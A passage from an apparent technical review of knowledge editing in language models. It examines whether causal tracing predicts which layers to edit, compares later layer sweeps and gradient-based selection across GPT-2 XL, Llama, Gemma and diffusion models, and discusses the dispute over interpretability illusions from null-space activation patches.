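Random error in the tracing effects would weaken any correlation with edit success, but there is a limit to how much it can explain. If *ρ* is the reliability of the tracing effects, meaning the share of their variance that isn't random error, then

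$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho}$$

Measurement error could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to an observed 0.05 only if the reliability were 0.01, meaning that 99% of the variation between facts at a given layer was error. For ROME's paraphrase score, where the typical correlation was about 0.18 in size, the same true correlation would require a reliability of about 0.13.

Tracing is not perfectly reliable. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, rewording a prompt about the Eiffel Tower moved the peak by up to eight layers. Repeating the traces with fresh noise and reworded prompts would give an estimate of *ρ*. Even if the error were very large, tracing would still be a poor way to choose the edit layer, though a better method might work.

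### Newer ways of finding the layers

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, checked causal tracing against two other methods. They studied LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion), which fill in masked words using the text on both sides instead of writing from left to right. The first method, MLP knockout, resembles representation zeroing but covers ten layers at the last subject token. The second, gradient attribution, multiplies each MLP output by the gradient of the correct answer's log-probability. It uses neither noise nor zeros, so the network stays in its normal state.

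All three methods ranked the layers in nearly the same order. In LLaDA, the rank correlation with tracing, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.90 for gradient attribution and 0.95 for the knockout. In Dream, it was 0.98 for both. Park and Jo then compared tracing with the success of MEMIT edits to four layers at a time. The rank correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream still worked well in later layers, where the tracing effect had already declined.

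In Dream, the localization methods agree with one another but point to different layers from those where editing works best. A defect in causal tracing alone would not easily explain this. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because Park and Jo averaged the gradient scores over the same ten-layer windows, which smooths the curves. The results are also averages over facts, and the localization and editing experiments used different datasets, so they can't show whether gradient attribution would predict the best layer for an individual fact.

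Park and Jo also found that the size of the tracing effect depends on the model's confidence in the fact. In Dream, the peak effect was 34% for the third of facts with the lowest initial probability and 53% for the third with the highest, at the same location. A fact can therefore have a larger tracing effect at a layer just because the model gives it a higher probability. The 2023 regressions didn't include confidence as a separate variable, so differences in confidence may have obscured part of a relationship between location and edit success.

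*Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to choosing a location for each fact, using a module that picks the layers to edit separately for every input. In Gemma 3, a model that handles images and text, edits at these layers succeeded 96.0% of the time, compared with 95.2% at layers chosen by causal tracing and 94.8% at the last three layers. On a finer-grained test of generalization, the scores were 76.3, 75.0 and 70.9, respectively. But the module did worst on the ordinary generality test, scoring 91.1 against 93.3 for tracing and 93.1 for the last three layers. These results suggest a small and mixed benefit, at least over tracing, although the paper presents selection by input as substantially more effective. Basic edit success again hardly depended on the choice of layers.

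Other researchers have moved from layers to smaller units. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons for each edit and reports better results on edit success, consequences and side effects than other editors that first locate a fact, including those based on causal tracing. This suggests that finer localization can help, but the editors also differ in how they change the weights, so the comparison doesn't show that edits work better on neurons more strongly tied to the fact. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) returns to whole layers and chooses them using gradients instead of tracing.

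### A perfect localizer

Researchers can always blame a weak result on faulty localization, however good the localization methods become. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, ruled out this explanation by deciding in advance which weights would hold the facts. They studied erasing facts rather than replacing them, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and questions and answers about fictitious authors.

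They first trained each model on the 90% of questions whose answers it should keep. They then randomly chose 10% of the value vectors in the MLP layers (the columns of the down-projections) and trained only those on the remaining questions. To erase the answers to these questions, they tried changing either the same 10% of vectors, which a perfect localization method would identify, or a different, randomly chosen 10%.

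Targeting the true location had no clear advantage over targeting a random one. Lee and colleagues tested four unlearning algorithms in both models and scored how well each erased the target answers while preserving the rest. On their main measure, which runs from 0 to 1, the averages for the two locations never differed by more than 0.007. None of the differences was statistically significant, and in several cases the random location did slightly better. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small benefit but probably not a large one.

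The algorithms might have failed to use the information about location, because they score an edit only by the model's final answers. Lee and colleagues therefore also trained the chosen weights to reproduce the MLP outputs of a model that had never seen the target questions. Changing randomly chosen weights reproduced those outputs about as well as changing the weights used to learn the facts. Changing weights that had played no part in learning the facts could thus produce the same model behavior and much the same internal activity.

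Boglioni and colleagues also chose the storage location in advance but reached the opposite conclusion, that erasing a fact from the weights that store it is thorough and hard to reverse. The two groups may disagree partly because Lee and colleagues didn't test whether retraining would bring back the erased answers. An edit outside the storage location could hide a fact as well as an edit within it but be easier to reverse.

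The result of Lee and colleagues also comes from a better-controlled comparison. They ran the same algorithm in the true and the random location, so only the location changed. Boglioni and colleagues mainly compared their informed method with three existing methods that use other algorithms. The strongest of these, SimNPO, barely targeted the right weights. Its precision score was 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the informed method and 0.5 for chance. Yet for numerical details such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted the attacks as well as the informed method did. Testing whether the true location makes erasure more durable would require running one algorithm in the true weights and in an equal number of random ones, then retraining both models and comparing how much of the erased information returns.

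## Layer sweeps in later models and editors

Hase and colleagues tested only GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Other researchers have since edited at many layers of newer models, including Llama, Gemma and several diffusion language models. Their sweeps show which layers work best on average, and one shows the most an editor could gain by choosing a separate layer for each fact. None repeats the 2023 test of whether an individual fact's tracing effect predicts how well an edit to that fact works.

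*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* cites Hase's 2024 doctoral thesis as follow-up work that confirms the 2023 result in additional models. Since Hase also led the 2023 study, the thesis is not an independent replication.

The newer papers number layers from 0, so ROME's default in GPT-2 XL, the 18th layer, becomes layer 17.

### Layer 1 or layer 5 in Llama

In *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli looked for the best layer to edit in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, which Meta released in 2024. Because tracing had failed to predict edit success, they tried all 32 layers. They made 1,000 CounterFact edits at each layer, always starting from the unedited model. They used ROME and a version of MEMIT that changes only one layer.

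They scored each layer by the harmonic mean of its success rates on edited prompts, paraphrases and prompts about similar subjects. A single low rate pulls this average down sharply. Layer 1, the second in the network, did best. ROME's success rates there were 100%, 98% and 86%, for a combined score of 94.15, and MEMIT scored 94.10. They ran no tracing, so the results only show how well editing works at each layer.

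Layer 1 also performed best in Llama-2-7B, although Yao and colleagues had suggested layer 5 a year earlier. Later papers chose other layers in the same model family. In *Golden Layers*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra swept the layers of Llama-2-7B with R-ROME, a variant of ROME that is more stable over repeated edits. Park and Jo swept Llama-3 with MEMIT, four layers at a time. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) chose their layers by causal tracing in *Moir*, a paper on protecting a model's other abilities during editing.

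| Model | Basis for the choice | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Suggestion from 2023 | 5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sweep with one-layer MEMIT on CounterFact | 1 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sweep with R-ROME on CounterFact | 4 |
| Llama-2-7B | Sweeps with R-ROME on four other datasets | 10 to 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | Sweep with ROME and one-layer MEMIT | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Sweep with four-layer MEMIT | 1 to 4 |
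| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Causal tracing | 3 to 8 |

Some of these disagreements involve tiny differences in score. In Llama-2-7B, R-ROME's rewrite accuracy on CounterFact is 0.9995 at layer 4 and 0.9969 at layer 2. On WikiCounterfact, another set of false facts, it is 0.992 at layer 12 and 0.989 at layer 3. With scores this close, a different choice of facts or scoring rule can easily change which layer scores highest.

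The best layer for one edit may also differ from the best layer for many. Yoon and colleagues chose layer 1 by testing single edits and used it for large batches. With EMMET, which inserts many facts under ROME's exact condition, 1,024 simultaneous edits to layer 1 lowered the success rate on similar subjects to 53.5%. They didn't repeat the sweep with batches, so another layer might have worked better.

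### One fixed layer or a separate layer for each fact

Datta, Liu and Chhabra asked how much worse an editor performs when it uses the same layer for every fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, Llama-2-7B and the 48-layer Gemma-3-12B with facts from five datasets. For each fact, they ran R-ROME at every layer and measured rewrite accuracy, the share of the new answer's tokens that the edited model predicts correctly under teacher forcing.

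They then compared editing each fact at its own best layer with editing all facts at the one layer that has the best average, which they call a golden layer. The table gives the results for four of the datasets, with accuracy for the separate layers first and for the golden layer second.

| Dataset | GPT-2 XL | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 1.000 / 0.999 | 0.969 / 0.967 | 1.000 / 0.976 |
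| WikiBio | 0.890 / 0.826 | 1.000 / 0.991 | 0.930 / 0.854 |
| WikiRecent | 0.997 / 0.989 | 0.990 / 0.979 | 0.999 / 0.979 |
| CounterFact | 1.000 / 0.987 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 1.000 / 1.000 |

This fact-level editing result doesn't involve the tracing effects of individual facts, but it still limits how much tracing could help. The first number in each cell is the best result from trying every layer, so no localization method could get a higher rewrite accuracy from R-ROME by choosing one layer per fact. In eight of the twelve cases, that number is at most 0.013 above the accuracy of the fixed layer.

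Datta and colleagues also found a statistically significant difference between the two approaches in most combinations of model and dataset. But the search for each fact's best layer includes the fixed layer, so the fixed layer can never do better on any fact. Some difference is therefore almost guaranteed, so its size matters more than its significance.

WikiBio leaves the most room for improvement, with gaps of 0.064 in GPT-2 XL and 0.076 in Gemma-3-12B. Its new answers are whole sentences about a person, such as one naming an author's best-known novel and the awards it won. Choosing a layer for each fact might help with long answers like these, at least in some models.

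Choosing separate layers might also help with paraphrases. At the best fixed layer for paraphrases, accuracy is between 0.80 and 0.94 on the two datasets that include them, so there is more room for improvement than with the original prompts. Datta and colleagues give no figures for choosing separate layers by paraphrase accuracy, so the size of any gain is unknown.

### The best layer depends on the measure

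The same sweeps show how much the best fixed layer depends on the goal of the edit. The table gives the best layer on CounterFact by different measures. Locality is the share of tokens that stay the same in answers about other subjects, and portability measures whether the model can use the new fact in a further step of reasoning.

| Measure | GPT-2 XL (48 layers) | Llama-2-7B (32 layers) | Gemma-3-12B (48 layers) |
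|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite accuracy | 18 | 4 | 35 |
| Paraphrase accuracy | 18 | 15 | 40 |
| Locality | 47 | 2 | 0 |
| Portability | 15 | 3 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 16 | 3 | 11 |

In GPT-2 XL, the best layer on most measures is close to layer 17, the layer edited in the 2022 work. Locality is best in the last layer, presumably because an edit there has very little effect.

Gemma-3-12B fits the rule of editing early or middle layers less well. Paraphrase accuracy peaks at layer 40 on CounterFact and ZsRE, more than four fifths of the way through the network. The best layer for the combined score is between 11 and 21 on four of the five datasets, but it is 41 on WikiCounterfact. An early or middle layer is still a sensible first guess for a new model, but these results are a reason to check it.

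Datta and colleagues describe the best layers as a property of the model that depends little on the data. This holds fairly well in their results, where choosing the layer on one dataset and testing on another changed rewrite accuracy by only 0.018 on average. But in Gemma-3-12B, the layer chosen on CounterFact scored 0.68 on WikiBio, compared with 0.85 for the layer chosen on WikiBio. A sweep with short, simple facts can therefore pick a poor layer for longer ones.

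### Comparing gradients for the old and new answers

Datta and colleagues also propose a way to find a good layer without making any edits. It uses gradients, which indicate how a small change to each weight would affect the model's loss on a given answer. For layer *L*, let *g* be the gradient for the old answer and *g′* the gradient for the new one, both restricted to that layer's weights. The layer's score is their inner product, added up over a sample of facts:

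$$\phi_L = \sum_i g_{L,i}^{\top}\, g'_{L,i}$$

The method discards layers with outlying gradient scores and picks the highest of the rest. The inner product is large when the same weights strongly affect both answers and affect them in the same direction. Here is an invented example with one fact and two layers of two weights each:

| Layer | *g* (old answer) | *g′* (new answer) | Inner product | Length of *g′* |
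|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | 3.16 |
| B | (4, 0) | (0, 4) | 0 | 4 |

The method picks layer A. Both of B's gradients are longer, but they involve different weights, so their inner product is zero.

The formal argument for the score is that a high value guarantees a small edit. To a first approximation, the smallest weight change that lowers the loss on the new answer by *δ* has length *δ*/‖*g′*‖. An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths. If *G* is the length of the longest old-answer gradient in any layer and the inner product is positive, it follows that

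$$\lVert \Delta\theta_L \rVert = \frac{\delta}{\lVert g'_L \rVert} \le \frac{\delta\, G}{\phi_L}$$

for a single fact. A higher score therefore lowers the limit on the right.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because the exact minimum change depends only on the length of *g′* and is smallest at the layer where *g′* is longest, which is B in the example. A large inner product also means that a small gradient step towards the new answer makes the old answer more probable too, which is an odd criterion for an edit meant to replace the old answer.

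Datta and colleagues tested the simpler rule on WikiBio. In Llama-2-7B and Gemma-3-12B, it did exactly as well as the inner product. In GPT-2 XL, it did much worse, scoring 0.49 overall compared with 0.73 for the inner product. The gradient for the old answer therefore helped in one of the three models, and the derivation doesn't explain why.

### Tracing, gradients and trial edits

Datta and colleagues compared selection methods by using about a tenth of each dataset to choose one layer and the rest to test it. Tracing picks a single layer for the whole dataset, so this is a layer-level comparison. The table shows rewrite accuracy on WikiBio, where they used about 30 facts to choose the layer and 270 to test it. "Trial edits" means editing the 30 facts at every layer and keeping the best layer.

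| Model | Causal tracing | Gradient score | Trial edits | Best fixed layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Tracing did worst in all three models. The gradient score did better, but trial edits on the same 30 facts came closest to the best fixed layer. Trial edits still missed the best layer on ZsRE in Gemma-3-12B, where edits on about 100 facts led to a layer with an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.98 for the best layer.

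WikiBio is an unfavourable case for tracing. Across four datasets and three editors in GPT-2 XL, the gradient score's overall result was on average only 1.94% better than tracing's. On WikiRecent, which isn't part of that average, the ranking differed in every model. With R-ROME, the gradient score did best in Gemma-3-12B and tracing did best in Llama-2-7B. In GPT-2 XL, SaLEM did best, an older method that uses only the gradient for the new answer. The largest difference between tracing and the gradient score in these three models was 0.004.

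Tracing also beat random choice. For ZsRE, Datta and colleagues averaged the results of three randomly drawn layers. The figures below are plain averages of rewrite accuracy, paraphrase accuracy, locality and portability. (The paper's own overall scores for GPT-2 XL are about 0.1 lower but put the methods in the same order.)

| Model | Random layers | Causal tracing | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|---|
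| GPT-2 XL | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Three random draws make a weak baseline because a single draw from the end of the network could lower the average considerably. Tracing might beat it just by avoiding the last layers. Drawing only from the first half of the network would be a fairer comparison.

In Gemma-3-12B, there was also a trade-off between paraphrase accuracy and locality that the averages don't show. Editing the layer chosen by tracing gave a paraphrase accuracy of 0.70, below the 0.77 for random layers, but a locality of 0.94, compared with 0.80. The layer chosen by the gradient score reached 0.88 on paraphrases but only 0.77 on locality. Someone who mainly wants to avoid side effects would therefore prefer the layer chosen by tracing.

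The GPT-2 XL results may also be unfair to tracing. Instead of using layer 17, as Meng and colleagues had, Datta and colleagues traced each dataset's own sample and evidently ended up elsewhere. On WikiRecent, for example, the layer they got from tracing had a rewrite accuracy of 0.962, while layer 17 had 0.989, the best of any layer. Layer 17 also did better than both selection methods on three other datasets:

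| Dataset | Layer from their tracing | Layer from gradient score | Layer 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | 0.967 | 0.985 | 0.999 |
| WikiBio | 0.689 | 0.748 | 0.819 |
| CounterFact | 0.942 | 0.959 | 0.983 |

The layer that Meng and colleagues chose with the help of tracing still works very well in GPT-2 XL, four years later and on datasets they never used. Their own editing sweep had also pointed to that layer, so tracing alone doesn't explain this success. The comparison also suggests that the result of tracing depends heavily on how researchers run it and which facts they trace. If two groups can trace the same model and arrive at different layers, the instruction to edit where tracing peaks is not very precise.

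The gradient score has a clearer advantage in speed. In GPT-2 XL, using it to choose a layer was about 30 to 60 times as fast as editing the sample at every layer. Tracing was sometimes no faster than making those edits, particularly on WikiBio's long texts.

### Why tracing matches editing in LLaDA but not in Dream

Park and Jo computed their rank correlations between tracing and editing, 0.98 in LLaDA and 0.33 in Dream, across layers. To measure edit success, they moved a window of four layers through each network, one layer at a time, and used MEMIT to edit 500 CounterFact facts in a single batch at each position.

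A rank correlation uses only the order of the values, so it can be low even when no layer is a bad choice. In this invented example, tracing effects fall steadily over five windows in both models:

| Window | Tracing effect | Edit success, model 1 | Edit success, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 95% | 96% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 98% |
| 3 | 30% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | 20% | 60% | 97% |
| 5 | 10% | 40% | 94% |

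The rank correlation is 1 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, but the order in the second model depends on differences of one to four percentage points. With 500 facts and a true success rate of 95%, chance shifts a measured rate by about one point, so layers with similar success rates can easily swap ranks.

In Dream, MEMIT succeeded on 97% of the facts at layers 4 to 7, which are in the early-to-middle region that tracing highlights. The figure of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that edits fail there. Edits also worked in later layers with smaller tracing effects, so a small effect didn't predict that an edit would fail.

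The 0.98 in LLaDA is also weaker evidence for tracing than it appears, as were the matching peaks of 2022. Two smooth curves that both decline with depth will agree closely, whatever causes the decline.

Park and Jo don't identify why Dream can be edited over a broader range of layers. One possible reason is that Dream started from the weights of Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, whereas LLaDA was trained from scratch. Another is that Dream is easier to edit. At its best layers, MEMIT succeeded on 97% of the facts, compared with 91% in LLaDA, so scores near the maximum may hide differences between Dream's layers. Repeating the comparison with paraphrases would help separate these explanations, because success on paraphrases was only 51% in Dream and 56% in LLaDA.

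Smaller sweeps of three other diffusion models show why testing paraphrases would be informative. Park and Jo edited 100 facts at each of five positions in the first twelve layers. In DiffuLLaMA, which started from Llama-2-7B, the choice of layer mattered more for paraphrases, where success ranged from 42% to 67%, than for the edited prompt, where it ranged from 86% to 96%.

In DiffuGPT-m, another of these models, tracing did not predict the best token to edit, although the earlier evidence for a match between tracing and editing was strongest on token position. The tracing effect peaks at the first token of the subject's name, but edits there succeeded only 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last subject token and 65% at the token after the subject.

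Comparing models gives another reason to doubt that a large tracing effect makes a fact easier to edit. Park and Jo grouped facts by the model's confidence and found peak effects of 65% to 86% across the groups in Llama-3, but only 17% to 31% in LLaDA, which has the same number of layers. The gap remained when they compared facts with similar probabilities, so differences in confidence don't explain it. Yet MEMIT's success rate on single-token answers was 92% in LLaDA, compared with 99% in Llama-3.

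### How researchers choose layers in 2026

Tracing is still a common way to choose edit layers. Datta and colleagues call it a widely adopted standard. Kwon and colleagues used it to choose layers 9 to 14 in OLMo-2-7B, 3 to 8 in Llama-3.1-8B and 12 to 17 in Qwen3-8B. The ranges chosen for the first two models don't overlap, although both models have 32 layers.

Friedman and Song combined tracing with trial edits in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers. They chose layers 3 to 10 because the tracing effect there depended much more on MLP layers than on attention. They also used MEMIT to edit the same 1,000 CounterFact facts in each of eight layer ranges. In this layer-level comparison, they report no correlation between the editing results and the tracing effects. They acknowledge that tracing doesn't reliably identify the best MLP layer to edit, but still use it to narrow the choice.

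Park and Jo stopped relying on tracing to choose which layers to edit. They tried every range of four adjacent layers and chose the one that did best on edited prompts and paraphrases together. This gave layers 1 to 4 in Llama-3, 7 to 10 in Qwen2.5, and 4 to 7 in both LLaDA and Dream. They ignored side effects when choosing because the ranges with the fewest side effects tended to be where edits were too weak.

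Using tracing to choose a default range doesn't contradict the 2023 result, which concerns individual facts. But trial edits are a more direct way to find a good default. Editing 30 facts at all 28 layers of GPT-J would take a little over an hour on one graphics processor, at the speed Hase and colleagues reported for ROME-era experiments. Larger models would take longer, but researchers have to run these trials only once per model and editor.

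Other design choices can matter far more than moving the edit by a few layers. Park and Jo edited the same layers of LLaDA but also optimized the new value on partly completed answers, which the model encounters when it generates several tokens. This raised the success rate on four-token answers from 27% to 73%.

Kwon and colleagues also kept the layers fixed and changed only the text used to estimate the matrix *C*, which protects old knowledge. They inserted 20,000 facts into Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT that restricts the update to directions in which the old keys have little component. The edited model solved 10.9% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K when *C* was estimated from the usual Wikipedia text, and 79.9% when it was estimated from text the model had generated itself.

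## How an edit can work in a layer that does not hold the fact

Edits often succeed in layers where causal tracing finds little of the fact. Faults in tracing may explain some of these cases, but an edit might also work without changing the stored fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that the edited layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, suggest that an edit can use a normally inactive pathway through the layer.

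### Overriding the other layers

Every layer adds to the residual stream, so information about a fact can build up across layers. Hase and colleagues propose that an edit to one layer can override what five or ten others have accumulated, whether the edited layer comes before or after them. They sum up the hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

Suppose that later layers read the location of Gazi University from the first coordinate of a two-dimensional stream, where positive means Ankara and negative means Glasgow. The second coordinate represents everything else about the university. Three layers add (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 2), for a total of (4, 4), which means Ankara. A fourth layer adds nothing until an edit makes it add (−12, 0). The total is then (−8, 4), which means Glasgow, even though the first three layers still add what they did before.

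Later layers rescale the stream to a roughly constant length before they use it. At length 1, the original vector is (0.71, 0.71) and the edited one is (−0.89, 0.45). The edit has also shrunk the second component, which represents everything else about the university, by more than a third. If overriding is the explanation, edits that need longer vectors should do more damage to the model's knowledge of the subject. The essence score measures this kind of damage, so it could test this prediction.

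MEMIT relies on contributions from several layers adding up. But it recomputes the activations after every step, so its success doesn't show that vectors from different layers are interchangeable.

How an edit overrides a fact depends on whether the edited layer comes before or after the layers that hold the fact. If it comes after them, its vector has to outweigh theirs. If it comes before them, it also changes their input, and they might retrieve something else or nothing. The edit would then have prevented the old answer instead of outweighing it. Researchers could distinguish these cases by editing an early layer and then freezing the later MLP outputs at the last subject token at their values from before the edit. If the model still gives the new answer, the edited layer's vector is strong enough without changes to those outputs. If the old answer returns, the edit depended on changing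 them.

Hase and colleagues raise a doubt about their own hypothesis. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages its performance, which suggests that each layer depends on getting the right information from earlier layers. If so, it should matter which layer adds a new fact to the residual stream.

This objection to ROME is weaker than it seems. Swapping layers moves fixed weights to a place they were not trained for, whereas ROME searches for a new vector at whichever layer it edits, and its calculation includes the later layers. Even if layers need their information in quite different forms, the search could still find a suitable form for each. The objection does count against a stronger version of the hypothesis, in which one vector would work at any layer. Researchers could test that version by taking the vector ROME finds for layer 6 and adding it at layer 12.

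One could also test the claim about strength by comparing the length of the shift *v − Wk*, which ROME's formula doesn't limit, with the length of the layer's normal output, and then repeating the edits with a limit on the shift. If edits work by overriding what other layers contribute, a tight limit should cause the most failures for facts to which those layers contribute strongly. Without such measurements, the hypothesis adds little to the finding that prompted it, because it allows an edit to succeed at almost any layer and doesn't predict where one should fail.

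### Dormant pathways

Causal tracing restores the whole output of one or more MLP layers. Makelov and colleagues studied a finer intervention that changes an activation along a single direction. Let *x*ₑ be the vector that enters the down-projection *W* at the last token of "The Eiffel Tower", and *x*ᵪ the corresponding vector for "The Colosseum". A patch along a direction *d* of length 1 replaces *x*ₑ with

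$$x_e + (d \cdot x_\chi - d \cdot x_e)\, d$$

The resulting activation has the Colosseum's component along *d* and is otherwise the Eiffel Tower's. Even if the model now answers "Rome" instead of "Paris", the layer may not represent the landmark's city along *d*.

The patch can work only if the two landmarks differ along *d* and a change along *d* can affect the answer. Makelov and colleagues point out that *d* can get these properties from two unrelated directions. Along a disconnected direction, the landmarks differ, but the difference does not affect the output of *W*. A dormant direction can affect the answer, but both landmarks have the same value along it. A patch along the sum of the two directions can change the answer even though a patch along either one alone could not.

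Many input directions are disconnected because the input to *W* typically has four times as many dimensions as the output. *W* therefore maps a subspace with at least three quarters of the input's dimensions to zero. This subspace is called the null space of *W*.

A layer with two hidden units and one output is enough to show the effect. Let the output weights be *W* = (0, 2), so that the output is twice the second unit and does not depend on the first. Suppose the hidden units have values (−1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower and (1, 0) for the Colosseum. The second unit is 0 for both landmarks, so the output is too.

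Now patch along *d* = (1, 1)/√2. The landmarks' components along *d* are −1/√2 and 1/√2, which differ by √2, so the patched activation is

$$(-1, 0) + \sqrt{2}\cdot\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, 1)$$

and the output is 2. The table compares this with other ways of moving information from the Colosseum to the Eiffel Tower.

| Replaced part | Activation after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (−1, 0) | 0 |
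| First unit (disconnected) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second unit (dormant) | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 2 |

If an output of 2 makes the later layers produce "Rome", the patch along *d* succeeds even though the layer's output is normally the same for both landmarks. The patch produces an activation that neither landmark causes. Replacing the whole activation fails because it produces the Colosseum's normal activation, in which the second unit is still 0.

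One could also say that this layer represents the city twice, with opposite effects that normally cancel, since a patch along (1, −1)/√2 gives an output of −2. Makelov and colleagues find this reading less likely. Their argument implies that nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network contains such a pair of directions, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task. The choice of description matters less for editing, because the layer's normal output doesn't distinguish the landmarks in either case.

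### From a patch to a rank-one edit

ROME's rank-one update has the form *W′ = W + abᵀ*, where *a* is the required shift *v − Wk*. For any activation *x*, the edited layer returns

$$W'x = Wx + (b \cdot x)\, a$$

The factor *b·x* determines how much of the shift each activation receives, and it equals 1 for the edited subject's key.

In the two-unit layer, suppose the edit should give the Eiffel Tower an output of 2. Its key is (−1, 0), and if the matrix *C* is the identity, ROME's formula gives *a* = 2 and *b* = (−1, 0). The new weights are (−2, 2). The edit has connected the first unit, which distinguished the landmarks all along but had no influence on the output. (The Colosseum's output changes to −2, an unwanted side effect that is hard to avoid with so few units.)

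An intervention on the activations can change the output in the same way as the edit without changing *W*. It replaces every activation *x* with *x − (d·x)d*, where *d* = (1, 1), this time not scaled to length 1. This adds *−(d·x)Wd* to the output, which is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and −2 for the Colosseum, the same amounts the edit adds. As before, *d* is the sum of the disconnected and dormant directions.

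Makelov and colleagues show how far this correspondence holds in general. Every patch along a single direction has an equivalent rank-one edit at the patched token. For the patch of *x*ₑ above, one sets

$$a = (d \cdot x_\chi - d \cdot x_e)\, Wd$$

and chooses any *b* with *b·x*ₑ = 1. The edit then applies to all tokens and not just the patched one, but in GPT-2 XL this made a negligible difference to the answers.

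Going from an edit to a patch is harder. An ordinary patch usually adds too little to match ROME, because *d* has length 1. Makelov and colleagues therefore used the intervention *x − (d·x)d* with a *d* of any length and looked for the best match, which has the form

$$d = \alpha W^{+} a + u, \qquad Wu = 0$$

Here *W⁺a* is the shortest activation that *W* turns into *a*, *α* is a scaling factor, and *u* lies in the null space. The first term makes the intervention add a multiple of *a* to the output. The second term doesn't affect the direction of that addition, but it changes how strongly the intervention responds to each activation, which allows the intervention to imitate *b*.

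### Factual recall in GPT-2 XL

To test whether this happens with real facts, Makelov and colleagues took 40 pairs of CounterFact facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly, five pairs for each of eight relations. They patched MLP activations from one subject's last token to the other's. For each pair, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find the direction. DAS uses gradient descent to learn which direction changes the answer as intended.

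Patches along the learned directions very often changed the model's answer to the other fact's answer. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in the null space, the effect disappeared. Replacing the whole MLP activation also had a negligible effect on the model's preference between the two answers. The null-space part resembled the difference between the two subjects' activations, as one would expect if it supplied the information that distinguishes them.

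They then made ROME edits that gave one fact in each pair the other fact's answer, and looked for a matching intervention on the activations. In layers 20 to 35 of the 48, the edits and interventions were very similar in their rewrite scores, the activations they responded to and the total change they made to the layer's output. Removing the null-space part from the matching interventions reduced every rewrite score to below 0.001.

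This last result is weak evidence about whether the layer holds the fact, because removing *u* should ruin most matches either way. The match requires *W⁺a* to produce the right output, so the fit can freely adjust only *u* to make the intervention respond to the right subject. The failure of whole-activation patching is better evidence, because the patch transfers everything the MLP layer has computed about the other subject. But single MLP layers in GPT-2 XL generally have small effects, even where tracing peaks, so the layer could still hold a small part of the fact even if patching it has a negligible effect.

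Most of layers 20 to 35 are above the region where the average tracing effect peaks, so the close match occurs mainly in layers that researchers would not choose from tracing results. However, the match covers only the edited prompt and the size of the change. Makelov and colleagues didn't test whether the matching interventions carry over to paraphrases or to facts that follow from the edit.

They also tested GPT-2 small on the same name-completion task as Zhang and Nanda. They patched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier research had found contributes little to this task. The table shows how much different patches reduced the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's. At 100%, the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's is higher.

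| Location of the patch | Learned direction | Without the disconnected part | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layer 8 | 46.7% | 13.5% | −8% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% | 127.5% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part hardly matters in the residual stream, where replacing the whole activation also works. In the MLP layer, most of the effect depends on that part, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthens the correct answer.

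Makelov and colleagues then searched for the patch again, this time with random weights of similar scale in the MLP layer. They kept the layer's normal output and added only the change that patching the random layer produced. The direction they found this way reduced the preference for the correct name even more than the one from the trained layer. The effect therefore did not depend on what the layer had learned. It was enough that information about the names reached the layer and that later layers could use its output.

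By the same reasoning, edits should work only in layers that receive information identifying the subject and whose output later layers can use. Many middle MLP layers should meet both conditions, whether or not they normally help recall the fact. The last layer normally fails the second condition, which fits ROME's failure there in GPT-J.

### The dispute over "illusions"

Makelov and colleagues call these patches interpretability illusions because a successful patch seems to reveal a variable that the layer may not normally use. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), whose group developed DAS, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition.

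They use an example from the original paper, a network that turns an input *x* into three hidden values (*x*, 0, *x*) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output equals the input, and the third value appears to carry it. Makelov and colleagues treat (0, 0, 1) as the right direction and (1, 1, 0)/√2 as an illusory one. Patching the component along either direction from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output to 5. Patching along the illusory direction changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

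Wu and colleagues then apply the test for an illusion to the right direction. It splits into a disconnected part and a part that affects the output:
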